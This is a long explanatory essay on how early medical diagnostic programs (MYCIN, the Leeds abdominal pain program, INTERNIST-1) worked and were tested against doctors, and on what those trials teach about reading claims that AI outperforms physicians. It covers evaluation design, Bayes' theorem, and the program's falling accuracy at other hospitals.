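# What early medical expert system trials teach about reading superhuman benchmark wins

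## How the early diagnostic programs worked and how they were tested against doctors

Medical expert systems are computer programs that give advice in one field of medicine, using knowledge collected from specialists. Research groups in the United States and Britain built the best-known ones, and some closely related programs, in the 1970s. A doctor entered a patient's symptoms, examination findings and test results, and the program returned a diagnosis, a ranked list of possible diagnoses or a choice of drug. A few of the teams compared their programs' performance with that of doctors on the same cases.

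Early diagnostic programs sometimes matched or outperformed doctors in trials. In 1971 a program in a Leeds hospital diagnosed acute abdominal pain more accurately than the most senior doctor who saw each patient. Later in the decade MYCIN, a program from Stanford University, performed about as well as infectious disease specialists in a blinded trial. Similar results are in the news again half a century later. Semafor's *AI outperforms doctors in ER diagnoses* (2026) reports that an OpenAI model outperformed physicians at emergency room diagnosis. In October 2026 Microsoft researchers described a tool that was more than twice as accurate as general physicians on complex cases, according to Reuters' *Microsoft develops AI tool that can diagnose ‘sequentially’ like a doctor* (2026). The OpenAI model's testers wrote in their abstract, reprinted by Medical Brief, that hard diagnostic cases have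 been the gold standard for evaluating medical computing for more than 65 years.

If a program could beat a senior doctor in 1971, it is surprising that such a result still makes headlines, and more surprising that so few of the early programs entered routine care. The reasons lie partly in what the programs did and partly in what the tests measured.

### If-then rules: MYCIN

MYCIN identified the organisms that were probably causing a serious bacterial infection and recommended which antibiotics to give. Its medical knowledge consisted mostly of if-then rules, 200 in 1975 and almost 500 by 1978. *Details of the Consultation System* (Shortliffe, 1976) includes several of these rules. One is roughly that if the organism is gram-negative (a result of a standard laboratory stain), rod-shaped and aerobic, there is strongly suggestive evidence that it belongs to the Enterobacteriaceae, the family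 that includes *E. coli*.

"Strongly suggestive" in the rule above stood for a certainty factor of 0.8. The specialist who supplied each rule chose its certainty factor, on a scale from −1 (disproved) to +1 (certain). The facts that went into a rule had certainty factors too. If the stain was certain (1.0), the rod shape fairly clear (0.8) and the aerobic growth less so (0.6), MYCIN took the lowest of the three, 0.6, and multiplied it by the rule's 0.8 to get 0.48 for the conclusion. If another rule supported the same conclusion, MYCIN used another formula to combine the two results.

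A consultation started with a single goal rule: if some organism needs treatment, list the drugs that might work and pick the best. The program worked backwards from there. To determine whether any organism needed treatment, it looked up the rules that could settle that, then the rules that could settle those rules' conditions, and so on. When it needed a fact that no rule could supply, such as the part of the body a culture came from, it prompted the doctor for it. The doctor could indicate how uncertain the answer was, or type WHY to get an explanation of the question.

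MYCIN may not have depended much on the exact values of its certainty factors. Its builders reported in *The Problem of Evaluation* that the program's decisions barely changed when colleagues altered the numbers over a wide range. They concluded that the content of the rules mattered more. Wyatt, of University College London, later wrote that the team's publications and EMYCIN, the software tool it shared with other developers, prompted widespread experiments with expert systems in the early 1980s.

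### Probabilities from past patients: Leeds

Of the three designs described here, only MYCIN is strictly rule-based. The Leeds program used statistics on how often each symptom or sign had occurred in past patients with each disease on a short list. Because this knowledge came more from case records than from specialists' advice, the program is not quite an expert system, though histories of the field usually discuss it alongside them.

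To get from such statistics to a diagnosis, the program used Bayes' theorem, a rule of probability for revising a belief in the light of new evidence. For a disease D and a symptom S it reads:

P(D given S) = P(S given D) × P(D) ÷ [P(S given D) × P(D) + P(S given no D) × P(no D)]

P(D) is the prior probability, or how common the disease is among patients of this kind before anyone asks about the symptom. *Bayes Theorem for the Clinician* (Hall and Round, 1990) gives the example of pulmonary infarction, in which a blocked artery kills part of the lung. In the example, 20% of patients have the disease. Pleuritic pain, a sharp pain on breathing, occurs in 80% of patients with the disease and 5% of those without it. Among 100 patients, 16 have both the disease and the pain (80% of 20), and 4 have the pain without the disease (5% of 80). Since 16 of the 20 patients with the pain have the disease,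 a new patient's probability of having it rises from 20% to 80% if they have the pain.

The same calculation is quicker with odds. The pain is 16 times as common with the disease as without it (80% against 5%), so multiplying the prior odds of 1 to 4 by 16 gives 4 to 1. A second finding, four times as common with the disease as without it, would raise the odds to 16 to 1. A computer can repeat this multiplication for dozens of findings and several diseases, which few people can do in their heads at a bedside.

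Multiplying in this way assumes that, among patients with the same disease, each finding is independent of the others. Hall and Round gave the extreme example of two tests that are positive in exactly the same patients. The second test adds no information, but multiplying again raises the odds anyway. Real symptoms overlap only partly, but this can still make the program's probabilities too extreme, even when it ranks the diseases correctly. The figures are also specific to the place where they were collected. Hall and Round advised checking whether the prior odds came from one's own population, and whether the original observers or test methods were different.

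The two designs overlap. Shortliffe pointed out that anyone can rewrite a conditional probability as a rule: if the symptom is present, conclude the disease with probability X. In practice, the designs differed in where the numbers came from (patient counts in Leeds, a specialist's judgment at Stanford) and in how the program combined them.

### Weighted disease profiles: INTERNIST-1

The Leeds program and MYCIN each covered a narrow area of medicine. INTERNIST-1, which a University of Pittsburgh group built in the 1970s, was meant to cover all of internal medicine. *INTERNIST-1, An Experimental Computer-Based Diagnostic Consultant for General Internal Medicine* (Miller, Pople and Myers, 1982) reports that nobody had yet adapted a program built for a limited field to more general use. INTERNIST-1 held profiles of more than 500 diseases, drew on about 3,550 possible findings, and had taken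 15 person-years of work.

A profile lists the findings that can occur with a disease and gives each one two numbers. The *evoking strength*, from 0 to 5, is how strongly the finding should suggest the disease. The *frequency*, from 1 to 5, is how often patients with the disease have the finding. Each finding also has an *import*, from 1 to 5, which is the same for every disease and indicates how important it is to explain the finding. *The background of INTERNIST I and QMR* gives as examples massive enlargement of the spleen, rated 5, and loss of appetite, rated 1.

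The program turned these ratings into points. A patient might have jaundice, spider-shaped blood vessels on the skin and a history of recent drinking. The published profile for alcoholic hepatitis gives those findings evoking strengths of 1, 2 and 2, worth 4, 10 and 10 points, so the disease starts with 24. The patient's appetite is normal, though, and the program subtracts 15 points because most people with alcoholic hepatitis lose theirs. If the patient also has a massively enlarged spleen, which the profile does not list, the program subtracts another 40, leaving a score of −31. Another disease probably now ranks first, or the patient has two diseases.

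To allow for a patient having more than one disease, INTERNIST-1 treated two diseases as rivals only if together they explained no more of the findings than one of them did alone. Otherwise, it allowed that both might be present. It grouped the leading disease with its rivals to form what doctors call a differential diagnosis, the list of diseases that could explain a patient's findings. It then tried to determine which of them the patient had, for instance by ruling the others out, and could then move on to any findings that remained unexplained.

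These numbers were also judgments. Miller and colleagues explained that the medical literature contained no true quantitative data for most findings, so they reviewed what there was and chose a rating.

### What goes into a comparison with doctors

In a head-to-head comparison, a program and a group of doctors answer the same cases, and the investigators score both in the same way. Case selection means the rules, stated or not, that determine which patients or written cases enter the test. Investigators might take every patient who arrives at a hospital with a certain complaint, or they might take published puzzles. INTERNIST-1's builders used clinicopathological conferences, teaching cases in which an expert reasons to a diagnosis before the pathologist reveals the answer. These cases were hard, and detailed enough for the program to analyze, but the builders warned that nobody should use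 such cases to validate a program for clinical use.

The comparison also depends on what information each side receives. None of the three programs examined patients. Somebody had to take the history, press on the abdomen, decide that the liver was enlarged and enter the finding, so the program's score depended partly on that person's skill. But written summaries can handicap the doctors. In MYCIN's first evaluation, specialists who worked from printouts of the consultations complained that they could not get an adequate feel for the patients.

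The choice of doctors matters just as much. A superhuman result here means a score above that of the human comparison group in a particular test. That group might be professors in the relevant specialty, trainees, or generalists facing cases they would normally refer to someone else, so the same score could be superhuman against one group and mediocre against another.

Investigators also need a reference standard, the answer they will count as correct. An operation, a biopsy or an autopsy often provides a good one for a diagnosis, but there may be no equivalent for treatment advice. MYCIN's builders asked readers to imagine that the program recommends drugs against four plausible bacteria, and the laboratory then grows a fifth, rare one that no expert had expected. The patient's outcome can't show whether the advice was wrong, because some patients die on the best available treatment and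 others improve on the wrong drug. The team therefore counted MYCIN as correct when it agreed with experts who had the same information, even if they all turned out to be mistaken. That choice is defensible, but a higher score then means agreeing with the panel more often than other doctors do, rather than being right more often about the disease, as it would if the standard were an autopsy.

When a program gives a ranked list, investigators must also decide whether the right disease has to come first or only appear somewhere on it. Judges who know which answers came from a computer may mark them differently. MYCIN's builders suspected this had happened in their early evaluations, and later hid the source of the answers. They also stressed scoring human experts on the same scale. Specialists disagree with one another, so without their scores nobody can tell how high a mark is attainable.

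For a yes-or-no question, such as whether a patient has appendicitis, a single accuracy figure doesn't show how many errors are missed cases and how many are false alarms. Sensitivity is the share of people with the disease whom the test flags, and specificity is the share of people without it whom the test clears. A program that called every stomach ache appendicitis would have perfect sensitivity and zero specificity. Moving the cut-off for a positive result usually raises one and lowers the other.

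The chance that a flagged patient is ill depends on how common the disease is, as well as on sensitivity and specificity. Hall and Round considered a blood test for rheumatoid arthritis with 90% sensitivity and 90% specificity, in a population where 5% have the disease. Per 100 people, the test correctly flags 4.5 and wrongly flags 9.5, so only 32% of those with a positive result are ill. Where 1% have the disease, the figure is about 8%. A program can therefore keep its sensitivity and specificity in a new setting and still produce mostly false alarms.

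### Better scores, better decisions, healthier patients

Reports of these trials tend to conflate three claims. The first is that the program scores higher than doctors on a test, the second is that people decide better when they use it, and the third is that patients fare better. The second claim concerns aided performance, which is how well doctors do with the program. A head-to-head comparison directly tests only the first claim. Testing the other two requires an impact trial, which examines whether giving people the program changes their decisions or their patients' outcomes.

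MYCIN's builders laid out nine steps for developing an expert system. Step four was a formal test of the program's decisions, step five tested whether its intended users would accept it, and studies of its large-scale usefulness came only at step seven. They wrote that few systems had reached step four and that essentially none had been formally assessed at step five. The distinction between these tests still matters. A commentator quoted in Medical Brief said that the 2026 emergency room study "does not demonstrate that AI is safe for routine clinical use."

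A program's better scores may not lead to better decisions. Doctors may ignore good advice or follow bad advice, or the program may be right mainly in cases they would have gotten right anyway. A more accurate estimate may also leave the treatment unchanged. Hall and Round showed that a doctor should treat once the probability of disease passes 1 ÷ (B/C + 1), where B is the benefit of treating someone who has the disease and C is the cost of treating someone who doesn't. If the benefit of anticoagulant drugs in pulmonary infarction is three times the cost, the threshold is 25%. Suppose a doctor puts the probability at 50% and a program correctly puts it at 80%. Both figures are above 25%, so the patient gets the same drug either way.

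The link between decisions and outcomes is even weaker. Some patients with severe infections die despite getting the right antibiotic, and others recover despite getting the wrong one, so it may take a large trial to detect the effect of better prescribing on survival.

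## Leeds, 1971: a program diagnoses abdominal pain better than senior doctors

Between January and December 1971, a team at the University of Leeds tested its program on 304 people admitted to the Leeds General Infirmary with acute abdominal pain. The team compared the program's diagnoses with the doctors' own, made while they were still working out what was wrong with each patient. Tim de Dombal, a surgeon, and four colleagues published the results in the *British Medical Journal* in April 1972.

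The team chose abdominal pain partly because it suited a computer. Doctors usually diagnosed it from symptoms and a physical examination, without lengthy laboratory tests, and an operation often revealed the cause soon afterwards. Seven diagnoses covered more than 95% of patients. Six were specific diseases, such as appendicitis, an inflamed gallbladder or a blocked small bowel. The seventh, "non-specific abdominal pain", was for patients in whom doctors found no cause, plus a few with conditions that didn't need surgery, such as urinary infections.

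### The patients and the procedure

Patients had to meet six criteria to enter the trial. Abdominal pain had to be their main complaint, it had to have started in the week before admission, and they had to come in as emergencies through the hospital's receiving room. The team counted each person only once. Patients also had to be able to give a medical history, which ruled out a two-week-old baby and an unconscious patient. Finally, doctors had to reach a diagnosis, which ruled out one person whose appendicitis was still in doubt after an operation. The 304 patients were therefore close to a complete run of one surgical unit's emergency admissions for abdominal pain, a much better sample of everyday work than the published teaching cases that INTERNIST-1's builders used.

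The computer received the findings that a registrar, a surgeon still in training, recorded on first seeing the patient. It calculated a probability for each of the seven diagnoses, and the most probable one counted as its answer. The researchers withheld this output from the doctors because it might have changed how they treated the patient. They also recorded the diagnosis of each doctor who saw the patient, then compared the doctors' and the computer's diagnoses with the final one.

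According to Hasman's commentary *Computer-Aided Diagnosis of Abdominal Pain*, the team prepared the list of findings by first checking how far doctors agreed on each item. It dropped the items that different doctors interpreted quite differently, defined the rest precisely and put them on a structured form. The program could not have worked well if the registrar on duty had understood "tenderness" differently from the doctors whose patients supplied its statistics.

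### The results

The program's first choice matched the final diagnosis in 279 of the 304 cases. The most senior clinician to see each patient was right in 242.

| Source of the diagnosis | Correct |
|---|---|
| Admitting doctor | 44.8% |
| House surgeon, the most junior doctor on the ward (266 patients) | 72.2% |
| Registrar | 77.0% |
| Most senior clinician to see the patient | 79.6% |
| Program | 91.8% |

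Chance would very rarely produce a gap as large as the one between the program and the senior clinicians. But a house surgeon and a registrar saw most of the patients, and a senior registrar or consultant came only occasionally, so the "most senior clinician" was usually the registrar. That is probably why the senior clinicians' and registrars' scores are so close. The program beat the doctors who normally made these decisions at Leeds, but the trial gives much less evidence about how it would have done against a panel of experienced consultants.

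There is no sign that these doctors were unusually weak. The team pointed out that the author of a leading textbook on the subject put his own accuracy at around 70%, although his mix of patients may have been different.

Telling appendicitis apart from non-specific pain accounted for 28 of the 37 cases by which the program beat the senior clinicians. The program correctly diagnosed 84 of the 85 patients with appendicitis and 136 of the 149 with non-specific pain, while the clinicians correctly diagnosed 75 and 117. The clinicians did slightly better on blocked small bowels, correctly diagnosing all 17 cases, while the program got 16.

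The clinicians diagnosed appendicitis in 27 patients who had non-specific pain, and surgeons operated needlessly on twenty-odd patients. The clinicians also mistook six cases of appendicitis for non-specific pain, and those patients waited more than eight hours for a decision to operate. The team calculated that following the program in every case would have led to six needless operations and no delayed ones. This is an estimate, because nobody acted on the program's output.

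### How the scoring affected the result

The program could not have correctly diagnosed ten of the 25 cases it got wrong. Eight patients had conditions outside its list, such as a bleeding ovarian cyst or a ruptured spleen. For the other two, the clinicians could not agree on the findings to enter, so the computer produced no diagnosis. Excluding these ten cases would have raised the program's accuracy from 91.8% to 94.9%, but de Dombal's team thought the lower figure was more realistic because a hospital can't know in advance that a patient has one of the listed diseases.

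Counting the eight patients with unlisted conditions hardly helped the doctors. Although they were free to name any disease, the senior clinicians got only one of the eight right. Without those patients, the program scores 94.3% and the clinicians 81.4%, so the gap barely changes.

Timing also favored the senior doctors. The computer worked from the registrar's first set of findings, but a senior clinician often saw the patient some hours later, when the signs had changed and the diagnosis was clearer. The team accepted this handicap to compare the program with real practice. The comparison with registrars is cleaner because both sides used findings from the same examination. The program beat the registrars by almost 15 percentage points, which suggests that it weighed the evidence better.

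Patients whom the admitting staff sent home never entered the trial, and it is harder to say which side this favored. It may have removed easy cases that the doctors would have gotten right, but it also meant that sending home someone who was seriously ill did not count against them. The result applies only to people whom a doctor had already judged sick enough to admit, and an emergency department sees a broader mix. *Diagnosis of acute abdominal pain in the accident and emergency department* (Wilson, Wilson and colleagues, 1977) studied 1,537 patients at the same hospital but had to exclude 341 because they had been in pain for more than a week, had some other condition that explained the pain, or turned out to have no pain.

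Conditions also favored the program, because its developers ran the trial in the hospital where they had built it. Liu, Wyatt and colleagues (2006), in *Systematic reviews of clinical decision tools for acute abdominal pain*, found that such tools tended to score higher when tested by their developers and when tested where they were built, and the Leeds program's accuracy was often much lower elsewhere.

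Non-specific abdominal pain was the final diagnosis for 49% of the patients, so giving that diagnosis every time would have scored 49%, above the admitting doctors' 44.8%, without identifying anyone who needed surgery. Overall accuracy is therefore a poor guide to a program's usefulness here. Among the other 155 patients, the program correctly diagnosed 143 and the senior clinicians 125, so its lead doesn't depend on the non-specific cases.

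The reference standard was also weaker for the non-specific group. Surgeons could see an inflamed appendix, but most people with non-specific pain got better and went home. If someone's mild appendicitis cleared up without treatment, a diagnosis of appendicitis would have counted as wrong. The doctors' decisions about whom to operate on also helped determine which patients had their diagnosis confirmed by surgery. This probably favored the doctors slightly, if it favored anyone.

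Liu and colleagues recalculated the appendicitis results as sensitivity and specificity. The program had a sensitivity of 98.8% and a specificity of 95.9%, compared with 87.4% and 85.1% for unaided doctors. It therefore missed fewer cases and raised fewer false alarms, and moving a program's cut-off can't by itself improve both.

### What the team claimed

De Dombal and his colleagues described the program as an aid that could help clinicians reach their own diagnoses, and denied having created a system of "computer diagnosis". In a companion article, they compared it to a stethoscope, which a doctor may use to check an impression and is free to disregard. According to Hasman, de Dombal later held that such systems should make up for human weaknesses rather than compete with human strengths.

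They also expected the program to be of practical value in only a small percentage of cases, and the trial's results support this. The senior clinicians were already right about 242 patients, so a perfect program could have corrected the diagnosis of at most 62, or about one in five patients. Some of those corrections would not have changed the treatment. But an unnecessary operation is a serious harm, so a program that prevented even a few each year might have been well worth having.

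### Counting the same evidence twice

The program reached these results even though it treated related symptoms as independent. Szolovits notes in *Uncertainty and Decisions in Medical Informatics* that researchers nicknamed the method "Idiot Bayes" because of this simplifying assumption and another, that each patient has exactly one disease from a fixed list.

To see what goes wrong, we can use an invented example with 100 appendicitis patients and 100 patients with non-specific pain, so the odds of appendicitis start at 1 to 1. Loss of appetite, nausea and vomiting each occur in 60 of the appendicitis patients and 20 of the others. Each symptom is three times as common with appendicitis, so a patient who has lost their appetite has odds of 3 to 1, or a probability of 75%. If the patient also has the other two symptoms, a program that treats all three as independent multiplies 3 × 3 × 3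 and gets odds of 27 to 1, or 96%.

But people who feel sick often lose their appetite and vomit, whatever the cause. Suppose that all three symptoms occur together in 45 of the appendicitis patients and 12 of the others. The correct odds for someone with all three are then 45 to 12, or 3.75 to 1, a probability of 79%. Nausea and vomiting add little information once loss of appetite is known, so they should have raised the probability by only four percentage points, but the program raised it by 21.

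In this example, appendicitis ranks first with or without the double counting, so a trial that scored only the top diagnosis would not detect the mistake. But double counting can also change the ranking. Suppose the patient also has an unrelated finding that is five times as common with non-specific pain. The correct odds of appendicitis fall to 0.75 to 1, or 43%, so non-specific pain is more likely. The program's odds fall only to 5.4 to 1, or 84%, so it still ranks appendicitis first.

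One remedy is to count how often each combination of symptoms occurs, but there are too many to count. The Leeds program used 36 items, and even if each had only two possible answers, there would be almost 69 billion combinations, most of which would never appear in any hospital's records. Gammerman and Thatcher looked for a way around this in *Bayesian diagnostic probabilities without assuming independence of symptoms*. They applied Bayes' theorem to hospital records of acute abdominal pain without making the usual assumption that symptoms are independent.

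Double counting can't have ruined the program's rankings in 1971, since its first choice was right 91.8% of the time. It is less clear whether its probabilities were trustworthy. On average, it gave the eventual diagnosis a probability of 84.7%. From this the team inferred that when the program was wrong, the right answer was usually its second choice. The average doesn't establish that, because it would be nearly the same if the program had given the right answer a probability of about 92% in the 279 cases it got right and zero in the other 25.

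### Replacing patient data with doctors' estimates

Collecting the program's statistics took a lot of work. Hasman recounts that several researchers at the time proposed asking doctors to estimate the probabilities instead. If that worked, a team could build a similar program for another complaint without first surveying hundreds of patients.

De Dombal's colleague David Leaper and others tested the idea in a study of 472 patients, published in November 1972. They compared the program's accuracy when its probabilities came from patient data with its accuracy when clinicians estimated them. The calculation was the same, so any difference came from the probabilities. Hasman reports that accuracy fell significantly with the estimates, and the team concluded that it still needed large surveys of real patients.

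Liu and colleagues report that, with patient data, the program detected 120 of 121 appendicitis cases, a sensitivity of 99.2%. With estimates, it detected 111, or 91.7%. Specificity fell slightly, from 96.0% to 94.8%. The doctors' own diagnoses of appendicitis had a sensitivity of 86.9% and a specificity of 86.6%.

The doctors' estimates were worse than the data, but a program that ran on them still did at least as well as the doctors on appendicitis. Its lead in sensitivity is small enough to be chance, but its lead in specificity is probably real. This suggests that the program had two advantages when it ran on the data: it used more accurate figures for how common each symptom was, and it combined the evidence more consistently than a doctor does at a bedside. It still had the second advantage when it ran on doctors' estimates.

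This matters for other expert systems because most of them depended on specialists' judgments. MYCIN's builders found that they could change its certainty factors a good deal without much effect on its decisions, but the Leeds program was evidently more sensitive to its numbers. The two findings don't necessarily conflict, since MYCIN mainly chose drugs, and one drug can treat several of the infections it might confuse. Together, they mean that nobody could assume a specialist's estimates were good enough without testing them.

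### The doctors improved during the trial

In 1974 de Dombal's team published a follow-up covering 552 patients that focused on the clinicians, whose diagnoses had improved during the trial. The proportion of inflamed appendices that burst before surgeons could remove them had fallen from 36% to 4%. This was potentially a large benefit to patients, because a burst appendix can spread infection through the abdomen. The gains shrank after the trial ended.

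In the 1971 series, the doctors did not see the program's output before they made their decisions, so something else about the trial must have helped them, at least with those patients. The structured form may be one reason. Hasman writes that clinicians seemed to perform better when they used it, probably because it led them to collect more of the relevant information. Feedback may be another, since doctors don't always find out whether their first diagnosis was right. In Wilson and colleagues' emergency department study, clinicians' accuracy on surgical disorders rose from 40% to 61% when they received regular feedback.

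The follow-up had no control group, so other changes at the hospital could have contributed, such as patients coming in sooner or a particularly good group of registrars being on duty. The reversal makes coincidence less likely, because any such change would have had to begin and end at about the same time as the trial. Still, a drop from 36% to 4% is so large that expecting the same elsewhere would be unwise.

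Sutton (1989), in *Computer-Aided Diagnosis*, argued that poor design, bias and selective reporting had undermined this research, and that the computer was less accurate than clinicians. Yet he accepted that patients had fared better where hospitals introduced it. He attributed much of the benefit to structured data collection and some to feedback, and thought future work should focus on these rather than on the computer. His criticism of the design applies more to the uncontrolled follow-up than to the 1971 comparison, which included nearly every eligible patient and did not show doctors the program's output. But his explanation for the improvement fits the Leeds evidence well.

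All this makes it hard to treat the senior clinicians' 79.6% as a fixed measure of human ability. It is one group's average over 11 months, during which the doctors were using a new form and knew researchers were recording their diagnoses. If the trial was already improving their diagnoses, they scored higher than they would have in an ordinary year, and the program's lead over normal practice was larger than 12 points.

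The same evidence also weakens the case for buying the program. Wilson and colleagues' clinicians gained 21 percentage points, more than the program's whole lead over the senior clinicians in 1971. The settings and measures differed, so the two figures aren't directly comparable, but a paper form and regular feedback could quite possibly have closed much of the gap. The 1971 trial compared the program with doctors working as they already did. To find out how much the program added, the team would have needed to compare doctors who had the form and feedback with doctors who had the program's advice as well.

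## What happened when the Leeds program went to other hospitals

In the 1980s de Dombal and his colleagues installed the program in eight English hospitals, and at some of them they tried to separate the effect of its advice from that of the paper form and the feedback. *Computer aided diagnosis of acute abdominal pain* (Adams, Chan and colleagues, 1986) reported results for 16,737 patients and more than 250 doctors. De Dombal was a co-author, and two of the hospitals, including the General Infirmary, were in Leeds, so the trial only partly tested the program in new settings.

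Most of the hospitals recorded diagnoses and outcomes for about a year before they got the program, then for a test period with it. The first period covered 4,075 patients and the second 12,662. By then the program ran on small desktop computers and compared each new patient with 6,000 past patients from 13 countries.

### Before and after

| Measure | Before | With the program |
|---|---|---|
| First doctor's diagnosis correct | 45.6% | 65.3% |
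| Surgical team's diagnosis correct after tests and consultation | 57.9% | 74.2% |
| Appendix already burst, among patients with appendicitis | 23.7% | 11.5% |
| Decisions that delayed necessary surgery by 24 hours or otherwise endangered life | 0.9% | 0.2% |
| Deaths | 1.20% | 0.92% |

The first row describes junior doctors who could use the program, not the program itself. The program's top diagnosis was right in 3,911 of the 5,739 cases with a known outcome, or 68.2%, compared with 91.8% in the 1971 trial. Doctors had skipped the computer for some patients whose diagnosis seemed obvious, but adding those cases raised its accuracy only to just over 70%. The program was still much more accurate than the first doctors to see patients had been without it, but no longer more accurate than the surgical teams were after investigating the patient.

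Part of the doctors' improvement came from recording an initial diagnosis more often. Adams and colleagues counted a missing diagnosis as an error, and the share of patients without one fell from 14% to 2%. Among patients who had an initial diagnosis, accuracy rose from about 53% to 67%, a gain of 14 percentage points, compared with 20 for all patients. That is still a large improvement, and it appeared at every hospital with figures for both periods.

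The evidence on deaths is much weaker. The abstract reports that mortality fell by 22%, but the difference was about three deaths per 1,000 patients. The p value, which appears in the results but not in the abstract, was 0.34. This means that if the underlying death rate hadn't changed, chance alone would produce a gap at least this large about a third of the time. Deaths linked to serious management errors fell from 0.17% to 0.04%. Chance is a less likely explanation for that drop (p = 0.04), but there were only a handful of these deaths, and somebody had to judge which ones to count.

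A before-and-after study also can't rule out the effects of other changes at the hospitals. Liu and colleagues were harsher, arguing that this was in effect eight separate studies with different designs and that it was inappropriate to report them as one.

### Forms, advice and feedback

Four of the hospitals ran a more informative experiment, in which they divided 112 doctors into four groups. All the doctors used the structured form, and some also had the computer, regular feedback on their performance, or both.

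With forms alone, the first doctors' accuracy rose from 45.7% to 56.7%. With forms and the computer it reached 64.8%, and with feedback as well it averaged at least 68% at every hospital. The forms therefore accounted for more than half of the gain from forms and the computer together. Adams and colleagues concluded from a statistical model that forms and computers had contributed about equally. They also thought the whole package, of which the computer was only a part, had created a climate that motivated inexperienced doctors to do the work properly.

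Friedman and Wyatt later reanalyzed the data and attributed far less of the improvement to the computer's advice. According to Liu and colleagues, the pair attributed the improvement of 27 percentage points after six months mostly to the form (14 points) and feedback (13), with only 1 point from the advice (the parts don't sum exactly, presumably because of rounding). Both analyses could be right if the advice helped doctors who got no feedback but added little for those who did.

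Liu and colleagues estimated that a paper checklist would be 100 to 900 times as cost-effective as the computer. They seem to have divided the price of a handheld computer, £70 to £450, by the price of a sheet of paper, at most 50 pence. But a hospital can use one computer for thousands of patients, while each patient needs a new sheet. The estimate therefore deserves little weight, though the case for trying the form first doesn't depend on it.

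### The trial at Whipps Cross

Liu and colleagues looked for randomised trials of such tools' effects on doctors' decisions and on patients, and found only one that met their criteria. Wellwood and colleagues published that trial in 1992, having tested the Leeds program with 40 junior doctors and 5,193 patients. According to the review, the trial had four groups, one of which had neither the form nor the program.

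These patients were almost certainly the ones from Whipps Cross Hospital in London who had already appeared in the 1986 study. That study included 5,194 patients from the hospital. Before the program arrived, doctors there saw 1,611 patients and admitted 689. The trial's group without any aid had 1,610 patients and 689 admissions. The other three groups add up to 3,583 patients and 1,332 admissions, exactly the totals for the hospital's test period.

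If so, the unaided group came from the earlier period and was not a randomised control, so any comparison with it has the same weakness as the rest of the before-and-after study. The 1986 design also suggests this, since every doctor in the test period was supposed to use the form. Only the comparisons among the last three rows of this table would then be randomised.

| Group | Patients | Admitted | Appendicitis cases that the first doctor identified |
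|---|---|---|---|
| No form or program | 1,610 | 42.8% | 29 of 102 |
| Form | 1,598 | 38.2% | 39 of 92 |
| Form and program | 986 | 38.5% | 35 of 73 |
| Form, program and monthly feedback | 999 | 34.2% | 26 of 57 |

Adding the program to the form made no visible difference to admissions. Doctors with the form alone admitted 38.2% of their patients, and doctors with both admitted 38.5%. Feedback may have reduced admissions further, but each group had only 8 to 12 doctors, so a few cautious ones could have produced the difference. Doctors with the program identified a slightly larger share of appendicitis cases than those with the form alone, but the numbers are too small to show that the program caused the difference.

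The four groups also did not differ reliably in burst appendices or needless operations. Both were rare, with only 46 burst appendices among the 5,193 patients, so the trial could easily have missed a real benefit.

The trial also tested the effect of offering doctors the program rather than the effect of following its advice. Doctors who had the program used it in about half of eligible cases, and they had its output before making their diagnosis, when it could still affect their decision, in only 39%.

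Among the same patients, whether the program did better than doctors depended on which doctors it was compared with. The two groups with the program included 130 people with appendicitis. The first doctors to see them, who were junior, identified 61 and the program identified 82. But Liu and colleagues also give a figure of 103 for "unaided doctors" on what appear to be the same patients. Those diagnoses presumably came from more senior staff, or from later in the patient's stay. The program fell between the two sets of diagnoses in both cases found and false alarms. It had 98 false alarms, against 64 for the first doctors and 149 for the "unaided doctors".

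### Accuracy away from home

The least favorable results came from Scotland. Sutton (1989), in *How Accurate is Computer-Aided Diagnosis?*, compared a program called CAD-A with clinicians in 6,962 cases at three hospitals. The clinicians were right in 65% of cases, CAD-A in 48% to 59%, and an amended version of CAD-A in 56% to 62%. Sutton concluded that systems based on Bayes' formula had no useful role in diagnosing acute abdominal pain.

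That conclusion goes further than the evidence. CAD-A used the same kind of calculation as the Leeds program, but Liu and colleagues list it as a separate tool. The program and the clinicians were also much closer on appendicitis alone. The program detected 81.2% of cases and the clinicians 80.8%, though the program raised false alarms in 12.5% of patients without appendicitis, against 9.5% for the clinicians. And a program that scores below doctors may still help them if it makes different mistakes. The study is still strong evidence that a program of this kind won't outscore doctors in every hospital that installs it.

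To see whether this was a general pattern, Liu and colleagues analyzed 30 studies of tools for diagnosing appendicitis, including simple scoring systems and neural networks as well as programs like the one from Leeds. They summarized each tool's accuracy with the diagnostic odds ratio, which is the odds that the tool flags someone who has the disease, divided by the odds that it flags someone who doesn't. A useless tool scores 1, and higher is better.

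In 1971, the Leeds program flagged 84 of the 85 patients with appendicitis and 9 of the 217 without it. The odds of being flagged were 84 to 1 for patients with appendicitis and about 0.043 to 1 for the others. Dividing the first by the second gives a diagnostic odds ratio of about 1,940. When Kirkeby tested the program independently on 77 patients in 1987, it flagged 13 of the 18 with appendicitis and 28 of the 59 without it. The odds were 2.6 to 1 and 0.9 to 1, so the ratio was only 2.9.

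The measure exaggerates differences between very accurate tools. If the program had missed two cases of appendicitis in 1971 instead of one, its ratio would have halved, to about 960. But this effect is too small to explain a fall from 1,940 to 2.9.

A *relative* diagnostic odds ratio is the diagnostic odds ratio from one set of studies divided by that from another. It was 8.2 for tools tested where they were built versus tools tested elsewhere, and 3.0 for tools tested by their developers versus tools tested by independent testers. For example, a tool with 90% sensitivity and 90% specificity in its home hospital would have a diagnostic odds ratio of 81. Dividing by 8.2 leaves about 10, which corresponds to a sensitivity and specificity of roughly 76% each. The tool would go from missing one case in ten to missing almost one in four, and its false alarm rate would rise by the same amount.

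The 8.2 is imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval from 3.1 to 21.7 (the abstract gives the upper limit as 14.7, apparently by mistake). It also comes mostly from comparing different tools in different studies, rather than from testing the same tool in different hospitals. We also can't multiply 8.2 by 3.0 to get a combined effect, because developers often test their tools in their own hospitals, so the two figures partly measure the same thing. The review also found that accuracy was lower in later studies, by about 12% a year on this measure, and the early studies included the Leeds team's tests in its own hospital.

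The Leeds program did perform well in a 1976 test at another centre, where it detected 31 of 34 appendicitis cases and wrongly flagged only 1 of 70 other patients. The sample was small and the program's own developers ran the test, but the result suggests that the program could work elsewhere under the right conditions.

Liu and colleagues also found that the tools seemed better than doctors at avoiding false positives, with a rate 38% lower on average across 13 direct comparisons. The tools may also have missed more cases, though that difference could be due to chance. The reviewers therefore thought such tools might help to confirm appendicitis but not to rule it out. However, when they kept only the four studies they considered least biased, there was no longer clear evidence that the tools produced fewer false positives.

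### Why the program did worse

One likely cause is that patients at the new hospitals had a different mix of diseases. Appendicitis accounted for 28% of patients in the 1971 trial but 6% at Whipps Cross. A program with the wrong prior probabilities can rank diseases wrongly even if its information about symptoms is good.

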